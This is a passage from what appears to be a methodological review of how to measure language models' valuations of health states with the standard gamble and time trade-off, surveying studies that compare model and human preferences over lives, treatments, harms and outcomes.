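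Refusals are likely to cluster around the worst health states, where the questions mention preferring death. If they are dropped, the values for those states will rest only on the prompts the model happened to answer. Some researchers suppress refusals instead. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) tells the model that a valid response always exists and that it must generate one. This produces complete data but hides which questions the model would have refused. *Mind the Gap* (2026) allowed the replies "Equal Preference" and "Depends", then excluded neutral replies from the analysis. A standard gamble should keep them, because an answer of "equal" at p = 0.8 marks the model's indifference point. Each such reply can be included in the curve as half a choice for each option.

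### Has the model memorised the values?

Value sets are public, and according to *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, researchers have used the time trade-off to value the EQ-5D-5L in more than 30 countries. A model that learned one of these value sets in training could calculate a health state's value by subtracting the listed decrements, and choose accordingly. Its predictions of people's choices would then be good because it had learned the published values, and they wouldn't show how it handles a condition outside the value set. Its answers about its own preferences would reflect the published values instead of those preferences.

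The researcher can first ask the model for the published utility of each state. If the model can state these values, its choices on those states are weak evidence of anything beyond recall. Training data from before 2026 cannot include the new UK table, but it may include the old one or another country's.

The next step is to describe the same state in new words, such as "You need to stop and rest on a ten-minute walk, and pain wakes you most nights." A large change in p* would suggest that the model was recalling a value associated with the standard phrases, although the new description might just sound worse. States outside the EQ-5D are a better test. For example, no published table covers constant ringing in the ears combined with itching and occasional dizziness. The researcher therefore has no human value for comparison, but can still check that removing the dizziness raises the utility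 and that both protocols give the state similar utilities. If the model's answers are consistent for EQ-5D states but erratic for these, it is probably relying on recall.

The cleanest solution is to compare the model's answers with unpublished human answers. Abdel Haq and colleagues did this by collecting the model's choices before they released their own survey.

### A severity ladder

A single utility is hard to judge, so the full experiment should cover states from mild to worse than dead. Human studies do the same for each participant. In *Valuation of the EQ-5D-5L with composite time trade-off for the German population*, every set of ten states included the worst possible state and a very mild one. A model can value every state, so we can also arrange them so that each is worse than the one before on at least one dimension and better on none:

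21111 → 21211 → 31221 → 32341 → 43452 → 54554 → 55555

The order of these states follows from their descriptions, so anyone who prefers better health should rank them the same way. Ajayi and colleagues, by contrast, had to discard 46 of their 146 ladders because another model did not clearly confirm the order of the steps. The Rotterdam students valued the second, third and fourth states by both protocols, so the model's answers can be compared with theirs.

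The last states may need the questions designed for states worse than dead. If a model gave 55555 its UK value of −0.567, it would be indifferent between immediate death and a gamble with a 36% chance of full health and a 64% chance of the state. In the lead-time version of the time trade-off, it would be indifferent between 4.3 healthy years and ten healthy years followed by ten in the state.

The reversed time trade-off needs more care with a model than with people. A person who answers a series of questions can see which life stays fixed and may treat it as the starting point. When each choice in a grid is a separate request, the choice between ten years in pain and seven healthy years is the same question in both directions, so the prompt has to state the starting point. One version says people expect ten years in the state and can exchange them for t healthy years. The other says people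 expect t* healthy years, where t* comes from the first version, and can exchange them for y years in the state. A consistent model switches at y = 10. The reversed question works only for states better than dead, because no number of years in a state worse than dead is as good as a healthy life.

Seven states, three procedures, 11 offers and 20 repetitions come to 4,620 requests for each reading, about as many as Ajayi and colleagues used for one of their ladders. Before sending the requests, the researcher should write down which results would count as failure.

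The standard gamble fails most clearly when the model does not choose the gamble more often as p, the chance of full health, rises. A less obvious failure occurs when the curves for all the health states rise with p as they should but reach indifference at the same value. For example, a model that takes the gamble whenever p exceeds 50% would give every state a utility of 0.5, and the protocol would be measuring the model's rule about gambles rather than how it values health states.

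The states could also come out in the wrong order. A single reversal within the margin of error is acceptable, but a clearly higher utility for a worse state is a problem. A model may make this error even if it can pick the better state in a direct comparison. In Ajayi and colleagues' experiment, models that compared two versions of the same outcome directly picked the better one 97% of the time on average. When the models compared each version with other outcomes instead, only 60% of the seven-step sequences were free of reversals. The standard gamble and the time trade-off resemble the second task, because neither compares two illnesses with each other.

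It would be a failure if one protocol put a state above death and the other put it clearly below, or if 32341 came out twice as bad as 21211 by one method and six times as bad by the other. In the Rotterdam students' uncorrected averages, 32341 is about 1.8 times as bad as 21211 by the time trade-off and 1.9 times by the standard gamble. Standard gamble utilities somewhat higher than the time trade-off ones would be acceptable, since people show the same gap.

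A control should not change a health state's value by more than the difference between neighbouring states. If the values of 21211 and 31221 are 0.05 apart and swapping the options changes either value by 0.10, the experiment cannot measure how much worse one state is than the other.

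## Do language models value life and health as people do?

No published study appears to have used the standard gamble or the time trade-off to measure how a language model values EQ-5D states or any other standard set of health states. Researchers have fitted utilities to models' choices between world events rather than health states. The closest evidence comes from studies that compared models with people on related questions, such as which of two lives is better, which cancer treatment a patient would choose, or which mistake would do the most harm.

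### Choosing between whole lives

The study closest to the time trade-off measured how much income people and a model would exchange for a longer life. Abdel Haq and colleagues had 2,907 Americans and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read pairs of stories about completed lives and say which life they would rather have. One story is about Mia, a folk musician who toured with her brothers, collected cowboy boots, never married and died of meningitis.

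A research assistant wrote 28 such stories, and the researchers varied each one at random. The main character's age at death ranged from 60 to 90, and their income ranged from two-thirds to four-thirds of what was typical for the job. In a quarter of the pairs, one story included a sentence about hardship at work. A sentence about good health appeared equally often.

The people made 29,748 choices, which the researchers weighted to match the US adult population. GPT-5.4 was told that it was an adult American and then given the same pairs, one per request. It answered every pair once with a single letter ("direct choice") and once after reasoning. The question asks about "yourself", but the model was told to be an invented American, so its answers are best read as predictions about people.

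### Why the model predicts a person better than another person does

Two people who read the same pair of lives chose the same one 61% of the time and different ones 39% of the time. The difference between these rates gives a correlation of 0.22. GPT-5.4's choice matched that of a randomly chosen person about 66% of the time when it chose directly and 68% with reasoning.

| | People | GPT-5.4, direct choice | GPT-5.4, with reasoning |
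|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with a random person's choice | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Correlation with its own choice on a repeat | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Estimated share of random answers | 30% | 9% | 6% |

Much of the model's advantage comes from its consistency. People who saw the same pair again four weeks later repeated their choice 74% of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues assume that a respondent answers at random with probability r and otherwise gives a true preference. Two answers to the same pair then both reflect that preference with probability (1 − r)² and are otherwise unrelated, so the retest correlation is (1 − r)². A correlation of 0.49 gives r = 0.30 for people, and 0.83 gives r = 0.09 for GPT-5.4.

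People agree with their own earlier answers much more than with one another, so random answers cannot explain all the disagreement between them. After removing this noise, the researchers estimate that an average of 80% of people prefer one life in a pair and 20% prefer the other. A respondent who always knew the majority's preference, but whose answers were as noisy as GPT-5.4's, would have a correlation of only 0.38 or 0.39 with a randomly chosen person. GPT-5.4 came close to that limit. The researchers estimate that it identified the majority's preference in 86% of pairs by direct choice and 92% with reasoning, and neither figure differs significantly from 100%.

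Predicting a stranger's choice better than one other person does is a weak test, since that person may be answering at random or belong to the minority. The same estimates of noise and disagreement imply that a majority vote among three people would predict the stranger's choice with a correlation of 0.29, rising to 0.32 for five people and 0.36 for nine. GPT-5.4 therefore predicts about as well as five people when it chooses directly and nine when it reasons first, whereas the UK value set is based on interviews with 1,200 people.

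### How much is a longer life worth?

A time trade-off depends on an exchange rate, in that case between years and health. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimated exchange rates with income by fitting an equation to the choices:

chance of choosing a life = β_I × (difference in log income) + β_L × (difference in log longevity) + other terms

The ratio β_L/β_I is the value of longevity in terms of income. If it were 2, a life 1% longer would be as good as an income 2% higher. Using the ratio also removes the effect of random answers, because random answers shrink both coefficients by the same proportion.

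The researchers report each of GPT-5.4's coefficients as a multiple of the human one. By direct choice, the model responded 1.84 times as strongly as people to longevity and 1.27 times as strongly to income. Its valuation of longevity was therefore:

1.84β_L / 1.27β_I = 1.45 × (β_L/β_I)

This is 1.45 times the human valuation. With reasoning, it was 2.02/0.89, or about 2.3 times. The same calculation works for avoiding hardship at work:

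| | Response, direct choice | Response, with reasoning | Value in income, direct choice | Value in income, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.27 | 0.89 | 1 | 1 |
| Longevity | 1.84 | 2.02 | 1.45 | 2.3 |
| Avoiding hardship at work | 0.87 | 1.56 | 0.69 | 1.75 |

All figures are multiples of the human figure. The direct-choice valuations do not differ significantly from the human ones, but the uncertainty is wide enough that there could still be a sizeable difference. With reasoning, the longevity valuation is significantly higher than the human one.

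Reasoning thus made GPT-5.4 better at predicting which life people would choose but worse at estimating what they would give up for a longer one. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes the model focus on the most salient features of a story, which helps it predict the overall choice but not weigh amounts of income against amounts of time. A researcher who chose the reasoning setting for its better predictions would have got a less accurate estimate of the exchange rate between income and time.

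The valuations of the stories agree more closely. The researchers estimated how much income each of the 28 stories was worth relative to the average story, apart from the details they had varied, and plotted the model's valuations against people's. When the model chose directly, the slope was 1.00, so when people thought one story worth 50% more income than another, the model on average did too. With reasoning, the slope was 1.28, which is not significantly different from 1. This is good evidence that a model can match the size of human valuations as well as their direction, but the stories mix family, career, hobbies and cause of death, so we can't tell from the result how people or the model valued any one of these. GPT-4.1 and o3 matched people about as closely as GPT-5.4 did, but two smaller models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, did worse.

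The order of the stories also affected choices, and people favoured the one they read first. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 also favoured the first story, 1.7 times as strongly as people did. By direct choice, it favoured the second story, about five times as strongly as people favoured the first. Randomising the order kept this from distorting the valuations. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found a similar mix of sensible preferences and sensitivity to order in choices between investment portfolios. Every model preferred more to less, and most of their choices were transitive, meaning that if a model preferred A to B and B to C, it also preferred A to C. But models often gave identical portfolios different weights when only the label or position changed.

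### The missing health result

The study could not establish how GPT-5.4 values good health compared with people. The standard error of the human estimate was 1.37 times the estimate itself, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.7 to 3.7 times the estimate. People may have placed a high value on the health sentence or none at all. GPT-5.4's response to the sentence was 4.69 times the human estimate by direct choice and 3.59 times with reasoning, but these ratios are unreliable because the human estimate is so uncertain.

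The wording probably contributed. The sentence in Mia's story says that she took care of herself and was seldom ill. The one in another story says that a man and his wife stayed in shape by mountain biking. Neither resembles the difference between full health and severe pain, and a reader could easily overlook either one among several paragraphs about work and family.

A time trade-off depends on this missing figure. Suppose people find seven healthy years as good as ten in state 31141. The study's equation uses the logarithm of longevity, so the harm of that state equals a loss of ln(10/7) = 0.357 in log longevity. Now suppose that, relative to income, GPT-5.4 valued health as people do but longevity 1.45 times as highly. The harm would then equal a loss of only 0.357/1.45 = 0.246 in log longevity, and the model would find 7.8 healthy years as good as ten in that state.

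If we instead take the model's response to the health sentence at face value, the harm becomes 0.357 × 4.69/1.84 = 0.91, and the model would be indifferent at 4.0 years. The utility could therefore be 0.78 or 0.40, depending on a number the experiment did not determine.

The study's income scale also has no point equivalent to being dead, which is zero on the utility scale. It can only compare one life with another. Everyone in the stories lived to at least 60, so no one chose between living in poor health and dying soon.

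### Patience and caution

Two studies of money suggest that models could answer both protocols differently from people even if they found the illness equally bad. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) used a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. The answers give a discount rate k, which is higher for respondents less willing to wait. In the usual formula, an amount A available after D days is worth A/(1 + kD) today. People in the comparison group had a k of 0.013, so $100 in 30 days was worth about $72 to them today. Claude and Gemini both had a k of 0.0016, which makes it worth about $95.

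If this patience extended to years of life, a model would give up fewer years in the time trade-off. For a state with a true utility of 0.75, someone who values T years of life in proportion to T^0.8 would be indifferent between ten years in that state and about seven healthy years, while someone who counts every year equally would be indifferent at 7.5.

Greater risk aversion would likewise raise standard gamble utilities, since a risk-averse respondent wants a better chance of a cure before risking death. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared two models with people from Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing in choices between lotteries. Both models were more risk-averse than the people, although o1-mini was closer to them. For the Chinese cities, prompts in Chinese gave less accurate predictions than prompts in English.

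Both differences would make a model rate illnesses as milder than people do. But choices about waiting a month for money are a poor guide to choices about giving up the last years of life, and Song and colleagues tested models that are now old. These results are better used to decide what to measure alongside the utilities than to correct the utilities themselves.

### Predicting a patient's treatment choices

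In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on choices between cancer treatments. They used a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose repeatedly between options that differ in several ways. The treatments differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, limitations on health, and cost to the patient. The researchers used the answers of real people with a history of cancer to generate 50 synthetic patients, each with answers to 48 questions. GPT-4 was given 28 of each patient's answers and predicted the other 20.

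GPT-4 was right 70.5% of the time when every patient's examples came from the same 28 questions, and 69.9% when the researchers picked the questions at random. Guessing would have been right half the time. With five examples, GPT-4's accuracy was 53%, barely better than chance. With ten it was 64%, and more examples brought little further improvement. The model evidently learned something about each patient from the examples, but this is a different ability from knowing in advance how people value health.

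Cheng and colleagues describe its accuracy as comparable to that of people who make decisions on a patient's behalf. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, which seems to describe an earlier stage of the same work, instead puts the typical accuracy of caregivers at 50%. The comparison with human surrogates therefore depends heavily on which figure for their accuracy is right.

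The earlier report also found that GPT-4's predictions fitted expected utility theory whether it acted as an assistant or as the patient. This could make it less accurate at predicting human answers to the standard gamble, because people depart from the theory when they weigh probabilities and losses.

An accuracy of 70% also does little to establish the rate at which the model trades survival for money or health. Suppose a patient would pay up to $10,000 for an extra year of life and a model predicts a limit of $30,000. The model still predicts the patient's choice correctly whenever the extra year costs less than $10,000 or more than $30,000. If only one question in ten falls between those prices, the model is right 90% of the time even though its valuation is three times too high. GPT-4 predicted more accurately when the treatments differed more conspicuously, but such questions often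 reveal the least about the exchange rate.

### Ranking harms in the same order

The most direct evidence on severity comes from *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of the harm that wrong answers could do. It collected 15,000 questions on subjects including medicine, law and mathematics. Seven models from several companies judged the questions four at a time. For each set, they were asked to suppose that an ordinary adult relied on a wrong answer to each question, and to pick the questions where a mistake would have the most and least serious consequences. The more expensive models were used only when the others disagreed.

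Lei and colleagues then gave 1,500 of the questions to 25 master's and doctoral students, with three students judging each group of four. The students' ranking and the models' ranking had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean identical order. The agreement went beyond broad judgments, such as that medical mistakes are worse than mistakes about trivia. The researchers divided the questions into 38 groups by source and by whether they had an answer, then shuffled the models' scores within each group 9,999 times. No shuffle produced a correlation as high as 0.71.

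A mistake about a drug dose is not a health state, and the harm depends partly on how likely the person is to act on the answer. But even a perfect correlation between rankings of actual health states would leave the utilities undetermined, as these invented disutilities show:

| Health state | People's disutility | Model's disutility |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Moderate | 0.25 | 0.30 |
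| Severe | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The model puts the states in the same order as people do, both columns average 0.30, and the correlation between the numbers themselves, not just their ranks, is 0.99. But the severe state is 12 times as bad as the mild one by people's figures and only twice as bad by the model's. Curing three mild cases therefore does more good than curing one severe case by the model's figures (0.60 against 0.40), but only a quarter as much by people's (0.15 against 0.60).

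A better test is to plot the model's utilities against people's and check whether the points lie close to a line through zero with a slope of 1. The slope of 1.00 for the life stories meets part of this requirement. But Abdel Haq and colleagues set the average story to zero for both people and the model, so the line had to pass through zero.

Lei and colleagues did turn their models' rankings into costs, and the method illustrates how hard it is to get from order to size. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each question a score η so that the chance of judges calling mistake i worse than mistake j is:

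P(i worse than j) = exp(ηᵢ)/(exp(ηᵢ) + exp(ηⱼ))

They then treated exp(ηᵢ − ηⱼ) as the ratio of the two harms. If judges call i worse than j in 95% of comparisons, that ratio is 0.95/0.05 = 19. But nearly every judge would also call a broken leg with a bruise worse than the broken leg alone, so the ratio would be similarly high even though the bruise adds little harm. The ratio measures severity only if equal proportional differences in harm always produce the same level of agreement.

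The resulting penalties run from 0.07 to 105, so the worst mistake counts as about 1,500 times as bad as the least serious. Squaring every penalty would increase that ratio to more than two million but leave the rank correlation with the students at 0.71. The researchers also had to choose the unit, and they set the penalty for the median mistake at twice the value of a correct answer, citing evidence that people weigh losses of money about twice as heavily as gains. This convention is reasonable for scoring models, but it doesn't measure how bad the mistakes are.

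A model may also rank harms sensibly but not use that ranking when making a decision. Lei and colleagues told four models to assess the risk of a question before deciding whether to answer, and scored them in a way that penalised serious mistakes. For three of the four, this instruction improved the score less than a simple hint that they could refuse. The standard gamble resembles deciding whether to answer, because the model has to weigh the severity of a harm against a probability.

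### Why repeated answers are not a population

A value set averages the valuations of people who disagree, sometimes strongly, and a single model does not reproduce that disagreement. Chandak and colleagues tested twelve models, and each usually gave the same recommendation when asked again, even on the clinical dilemmas that divided the 25 physicians.

The models did respond to the details of the cases. Reversing the ethical content of the key sentences changed 23% of their recommendations. Rewording those sentences changed less than 9%, and repeating the original case changed 3%. The models' written replies also covered, on average, 86% of the values that favoured either recommendation, but the models still nearly always chose the same side of the dilemma.

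Language models also differ from people in how they allocate scarce organs. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026) describes a Penn State study that compared how models and people chose which patient should receive the only available kidney. The models weighted the patients' characteristics differently than people did and showed little of the indecision that people express.

In the life-story experiment, an average of 20% of people truly preferred the less popular life. When asked to choose directly, GPT-5.4 answered at random about 9% of the time, and half of those answers would favor the less popular life by chance. On a pair where its other answers matched the majority's preference, it would therefore choose the less popular life in only about 4% of requests. Those choices would be random and would not reflect the views of the people who preferred that life.

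A model that follows the majority can misestimate mean utility, because the mean depends on everyone's answers. Suppose three people have standard gamble indifference points of 0.98, 0.90 and 0.40. Their mean utility is 0.76, but the model would switch from refusing the gamble to accepting it at 0.90. Repeating each question a thousand times would give a very narrow confidence interval around 0.90 without bringing the estimate closer to 0.76.

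Researchers could try to recover the spread by telling the model which person to imitate. Abdel Haq and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and in another version added the person's answers to eight questions on subjects such as longevity, money and risk. Neither version meaningfully improved the model's match with people's choices.

Using many different models instead would produce more variety, but it might not match the variety among people. Chandak and colleagues used the clinical recommendations to estimate how much weight each model and physician gave to four values: respecting the patient's wishes, doing good, avoiding harm and treating people fairly. The twelve models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did. Yet four of them, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, gave the patient's wishes only 6–13% of the weight,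 compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. These percentages depend on judgements about which values each recommendation serves. When other physicians repeated those judgements, the ranking of the four values stayed the same for only two of the twelve models.

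## Do a model's choices fit a single utility scale?

If a model's choices put state 31141 at 0.7, that number should help predict the model's other choices, including some the researcher has not yet asked about. Otherwise the utility only summarises the answers that produced it. In February 2025, Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a single utility scale could fit models' choices, though they did not use health states. They asked 23 models to compare outcomes as different as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth.

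### From pairwise choices to utilities

Each of the 500 outcomes was a short sentence. The researchers presented two of them to the model as observations about the world and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model could answer only "A" or "B". They usually repeated each question ten times and put the options in both orders. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used a program to choose which pairs to compare, first at random and then favouring pairs that looked evenly matched and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons.

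To turn the choices into utilities, the researchers fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome a mean utility μ and a spread σ. It treats every choice as if the language model drew a value for each outcome from a bell curve with that mean and spread, then picked the outcome with the higher value. The chance of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

Φ turns a distance into a probability, which is 0.50 at a distance of 0, 0.84 at 1 and 0.98 at 2. Suppose x has a mean of 1.0 and a spread of 0.6, while y has a mean of 0.4 and a spread of 0.8. The means differ by 0.6 and the square root of the summed squared spreads is 1, so the language model should choose x with probability Φ(0.6) = 0.73. Fitting adjusts all the means and spreads until these probabilities match the observed choices as closely as possible.

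A scale with enough adjustable numbers can fit almost any set of choices, so the researchers left some pairs out of the fit and used the utilities to predict the model's choices on those pairs. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and reached an average accuracy of 94%. But in the original study, a prediction was counted as accurate if it identified the option the model chose more often. This depends only on which utility is higher, so cubing every utility would distort the distances between outcomes without changing the accuracy.

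### Do the choices go round in circles?

No utility scale can represent a model that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues drew sets of three outcomes at random and calculated that the probability of such a cycle was below 1% for the largest models. If each choice were a coin flip, a cycle would occur 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible results of three comparisons are cycles.

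*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) found much less consistency. It tested how five models chose between moral principles in six groups of stories that differed in severity, each in two orders. A single ranking of the principles fitted only 36 of the 60 resulting sets of choices. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of 12. The difference is probably partly due to what the models ranked. Three outcomes drawn at random from a list that includes both kayaks and asteroid strikes usually differ greatly in value, so they are easy to rank consistently. Neighbouring health states, such as 21211 and 31221, are much closer in value, so a low cycle rate on the 500 outcomes is weak evidence that a model would rank such states consistently.

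The improvement with size is also less certain than it first seemed. Ajayi and colleagues, who tested whether making an outcome better ever made a model choose it less often, found no steady gain across the three sizes of GPT-5.4:

| | Immediate answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41% | 59% |

The figures are the share of seven-step sequences with no reversals. This is a strict test, since one stray answer out of 20 can create a reversal between two closely matched steps. But it tests more than whether a utility scale fits a fixed list of outcomes. Ajayi and colleagues argue that such a fit is easy to achieve, and that coherent values should also carry over to new versions of the same choice.

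### An order is not a scale

Severity ratios need distances as well as an order, and the Thurstonian model infers distances from how often the choices flip. Take three outcomes: ten years in full health (F), ten years in state 31141 (S) and immediate death (D). Suppose a model chooses F over S 70% of the time and S over D 95% of the time, and all the spreads are equal, with the square root in the formula set to 1. The distance from F to S is then 0.52, because Φ(0.52) = 0.70, and the distance from S to D is 1.64. Setting death at 0 and full health at 1 gives:

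H(S) = (μ(S) − μ(D)) / (μ(F) − μ(D)) = 1.64/2.16 = 0.76

Now suppose the model always chooses F over S, S over D and F over D. A distance of 5 from F to S and 5 from S to D predicts those answers almost perfectly and gives S a utility of 0.5. Distances of 5 and 45 predict them just as well but give S a utility of 0.9. The answers show the order of the three outcomes but not how far apart they are.

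Adding outcomes between F and D can help, because the model may choose inconsistently between close neighbours even if it always makes the same choice between F and D. The distance from F to D would then be the sum of the distances between neighbours. But these distances would still measure how consistently the model chooses one outcome over another, which need not match how much the difference matters, as with Lei and colleagues' penalties for wrong answers.

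The standard gamble avoids this problem because its distances come from the probabilities in the prompt. Even if a model always makes the same choice when given the same prompt, the researcher can calculate a utility from the probability at which its choice switches, but this calculation relies on expected utility theory.

Mazeika and colleagues used a similar approach for delayed payments. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months, then fitted a curve to find the point of indifference for each delay. GPT-4o's indifference points closely followed a hyperbolic discount curve, the shape economists often find in people. The researchers left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve. The same method should therefore work for the time trade-off with some models and fail with others.

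### Lotteries and the standard gamble

The inconsistency in a model's choices could happen to match how it treats probabilities, and the lottery experiments come closest to testing this. A lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. Mazeika and colleagues added lotteries to the pairwise choices, estimated each lottery's utility from the model's answers, and compared it with the probability-weighted average utility of the lottery's outcomes. The average gap between the two was smaller in more capable models.

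They also tested uncertain events with no stated probabilities. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of individual candidates winning, weighted by how likely the model thought each win was. Across models, the gap between an event's utility and this weighted average tended to be smaller when scores were higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge (correlation −0.68).

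If lotteries fit the scale exactly, the Thurstonian method and the standard gamble must give a health state the same utility. Let L be a gamble with probability p of F and 1 − p of D. Expected utility theory requires:

μ(L) = pμ(F) + (1 − p)μ(D)

At the indifference point the gamble is as good as the state, so μ(L) = μ(S). Rearranging gives:

(μ(S) − μ(D)) / (μ(F) − μ(D)) = p

The left side is the utility from the Thurstonian method and the right side is the one from the standard gamble. In the example above, where the utility is 0.76, the model should therefore start taking the gamble when the chance of full health reaches 76%. If it waited until 85%, either its hesitation would be a poor measure of distance or it would be weighing probabilities differently than the theory assumes.

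Nobody appears to have run this comparison with health states, and the published lotteries cannot replace it. They show that the gap shrinks in more capable models, but not that it is small enough for valuing health states. The fitted utilities ran from roughly −3 to 3. If death and full health were 2 units apart on that scale, an error of 0.2 units would change a health-state utility by 0.1, which is more than the difference between many neighbouring states. Even chances are also an easier test than the probabilities needed to value a mild state, which has an indifference point of 95% or 99%. People's weighting of probabilities is badly distorted in that range, and a model's might be too.

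Direct tests of the theory's axioms have given it less support. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes an experiment from the same year that found widespread violations, though fewer when models reasoned for longer. Two of the axioms matter especially for the standard gamble. Under continuity, if F is better than S and S is better than D, some gamble between F and D is exactly as good as S, so an indifference point exists. Under independence, mixing the same third outcome into two options with the same probability does not change which one is better. If continuity holds but independence fails, the indifference point exists but need not equal the utility of S.

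### Exchange rates between lives

The best-known results from Mazeika and colleagues' study concern how many lives in one country a model treats as equal to one life in another. The researchers gave models choices between saving different numbers of people from terminal illness, estimated a utility for each number, and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

N is the number of people saved, a is how strongly utility responds to that number, and b is the utility of saving one person, since ln 1 = 0. To read off an exchange rate, we find the numbers at which two countries' curves reach the same height. If both have the same slope a, then:

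N₂/N₁ = exp[(b₁ − b₂)/a]

With a = 0.5 and a difference in b of 1.15, the rate is exp(2.3), or about 10 people from the second country for each person from the first. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about 10 American lives, and that one atheist's life was worth a similar number of Christian lives.

Because of the exponential, these rates are very sensitive to the slope. If the slope in the example were 0.25 instead of 0.5, the same difference in b would give a rate of 100. A shallow slope means that the number of people each option saves has little effect on the model's choices. A model with a very shallow slope therefore gets a very large exchange rate even if it only slightly favours one country.

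The logarithmic curve also conflicts with how health economists add up benefits. Mazeika and colleagues applied the same method to quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) for particular individuals, and again found that logarithmic curves fitted GPT-4o's utilities closely. On such a curve, going from 1 QALY to 10 is worth as much as going from 10 to 100, whereas health economists would count the second gain as ten times the first. The curve may partly come from the method. If a model picks 20 lives over 10 as reliably as it picks 2,000 over 1,000, the Thurstonian fit has to put the same utility gap between the options in each pair, regardless of the model's estimate of how much good each option would do.

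A later replication applied a similar method to newer models and again found very unequal rates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued saving a white person from terminal illness about one-eighth as much as saving a Black person and one-eighteenth as much as saving a South Asian person. GPT-5 valued most racial groups almost equally, but valued white people only about one-twentieth as much as the others. Only Grok 4 Fast valued people roughly equally across race and sex.

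When Claude Haiku 4.5 compared groups defined by immigration status, it ranked "undocumented immigrants" highest and "illegal aliens" second lowest, although the two terms refer to largely the same people. This suggests that the labels matter as much as the people. Because the rate changes so much with the name, it cannot simply measure the value of a life.

### Two pieces of news, or one choice?

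Critics of the original study objected that its prompt did not specify that the two options were mutually exclusive. A model might choose which "state of the world" it prefers, one in which 600 Christians have been saved or one in which 500 Muslims have been saved, when both could be true. Its choice may therefore reflect which option would be better news, including what else that news implies. Learning that someone in the United States has recovered from malaria is good, but it also suggests that malaria is spreading there.

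One critic reran the experiment on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, stating in each option who would be saved and who would die. One option saved the 600 Christians while the 500 Muslims died, and the other did the reverse. With this wording, the models' preferences between religions and between countries became much weaker.

The study's first author replied that the team had meant each outcome to be judged against an assumed baseline, and that options with the extra deaths written out describe different states of the world, so their utilities need not match. The author also argued that the phrase "would otherwise die" already made the choice clear in the questions about terminal illness. The first point is reasonable, but it means that the exchange rates describe how good a piece of news is relative to a baseline, which is not what a decision about whom to save requires. The second does not explain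 why the gaps shrank when the prompt stated both consequences. The author did agree that the models have no single utility function, and reported that letting them reason first brought the exchange rates much closer to one for one.

The claim that GPT-4o values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American has a similar problem. In a smaller test, GPT-4o mini valued QALYs more when they went to "you" than when the prompt added that "you" was an AI assistant. The original wording may have led GPT-4o to answer as if it were a person.

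The standard gamble and the time trade-off are safer in this respect because one person cannot live out both options, but the prompt still has to specify who that person is.

### Consistent answers that change with the setting

A model's utility scale can be consistent within one prompt but change in another. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models compare 50 outcomes, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The broad order of different kinds of outcome stayed the same, but the order within some kinds changed, and exchange rates between outcomes shifted by a median factor of 2.47. If severity ratios shifted as much, a health state 12 times as bad as another in one context could be about 5 or 30 times as bad in a different one.

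Mazeika and colleagues had found almost no change when they placed their questions after long records of software engineering work. The two results are compatible because the engineering records had nothing to do with the choice, while Trhlik and colleagues made the choice part of the writing task. People are probably more likely to ask a model about illness while writing an article about it than while debugging.

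Economic games show the same combination of consistency and sensitivity. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, gave models the dictator game, in which one player divides a pot of money and keeps all of it if the other refuses the offer. Most models offered close to half, and the size of the pot made almost no difference. The researchers could describe the offers with a simple utility function:

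v(p) = (1 − p) − α max(1 − 2p, 0) − β max(2p − 1, 0)

Here p is the share offered, α is the dislike of keeping more than the other player, and β is the dislike of keeping less. The best offer is nothing if α is below 0.5 and half if α is above 0.5. The estimate of α for Mistral Small 3.1 was about 1.5, compared with about 0.4 for people in earlier experiments.

Yet the same model's offer depended on its role in the prompt. It recommended giving away about 1% of the pot when it advised the player, but offered about 16% when the prompt addressed it as a participant and about 44% when the prompt described the game from outside and told it to act as Player A. A researcher might similarly ask a model to value a health state as an adviser, as itself, or as an invented patient. When Cook and colleagues described the same payoffs as a currency trade, the two Llama 4 models offered nothing. That change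 is easier to defend than the differences between roles, since a person might also share with another player but not with a bank.

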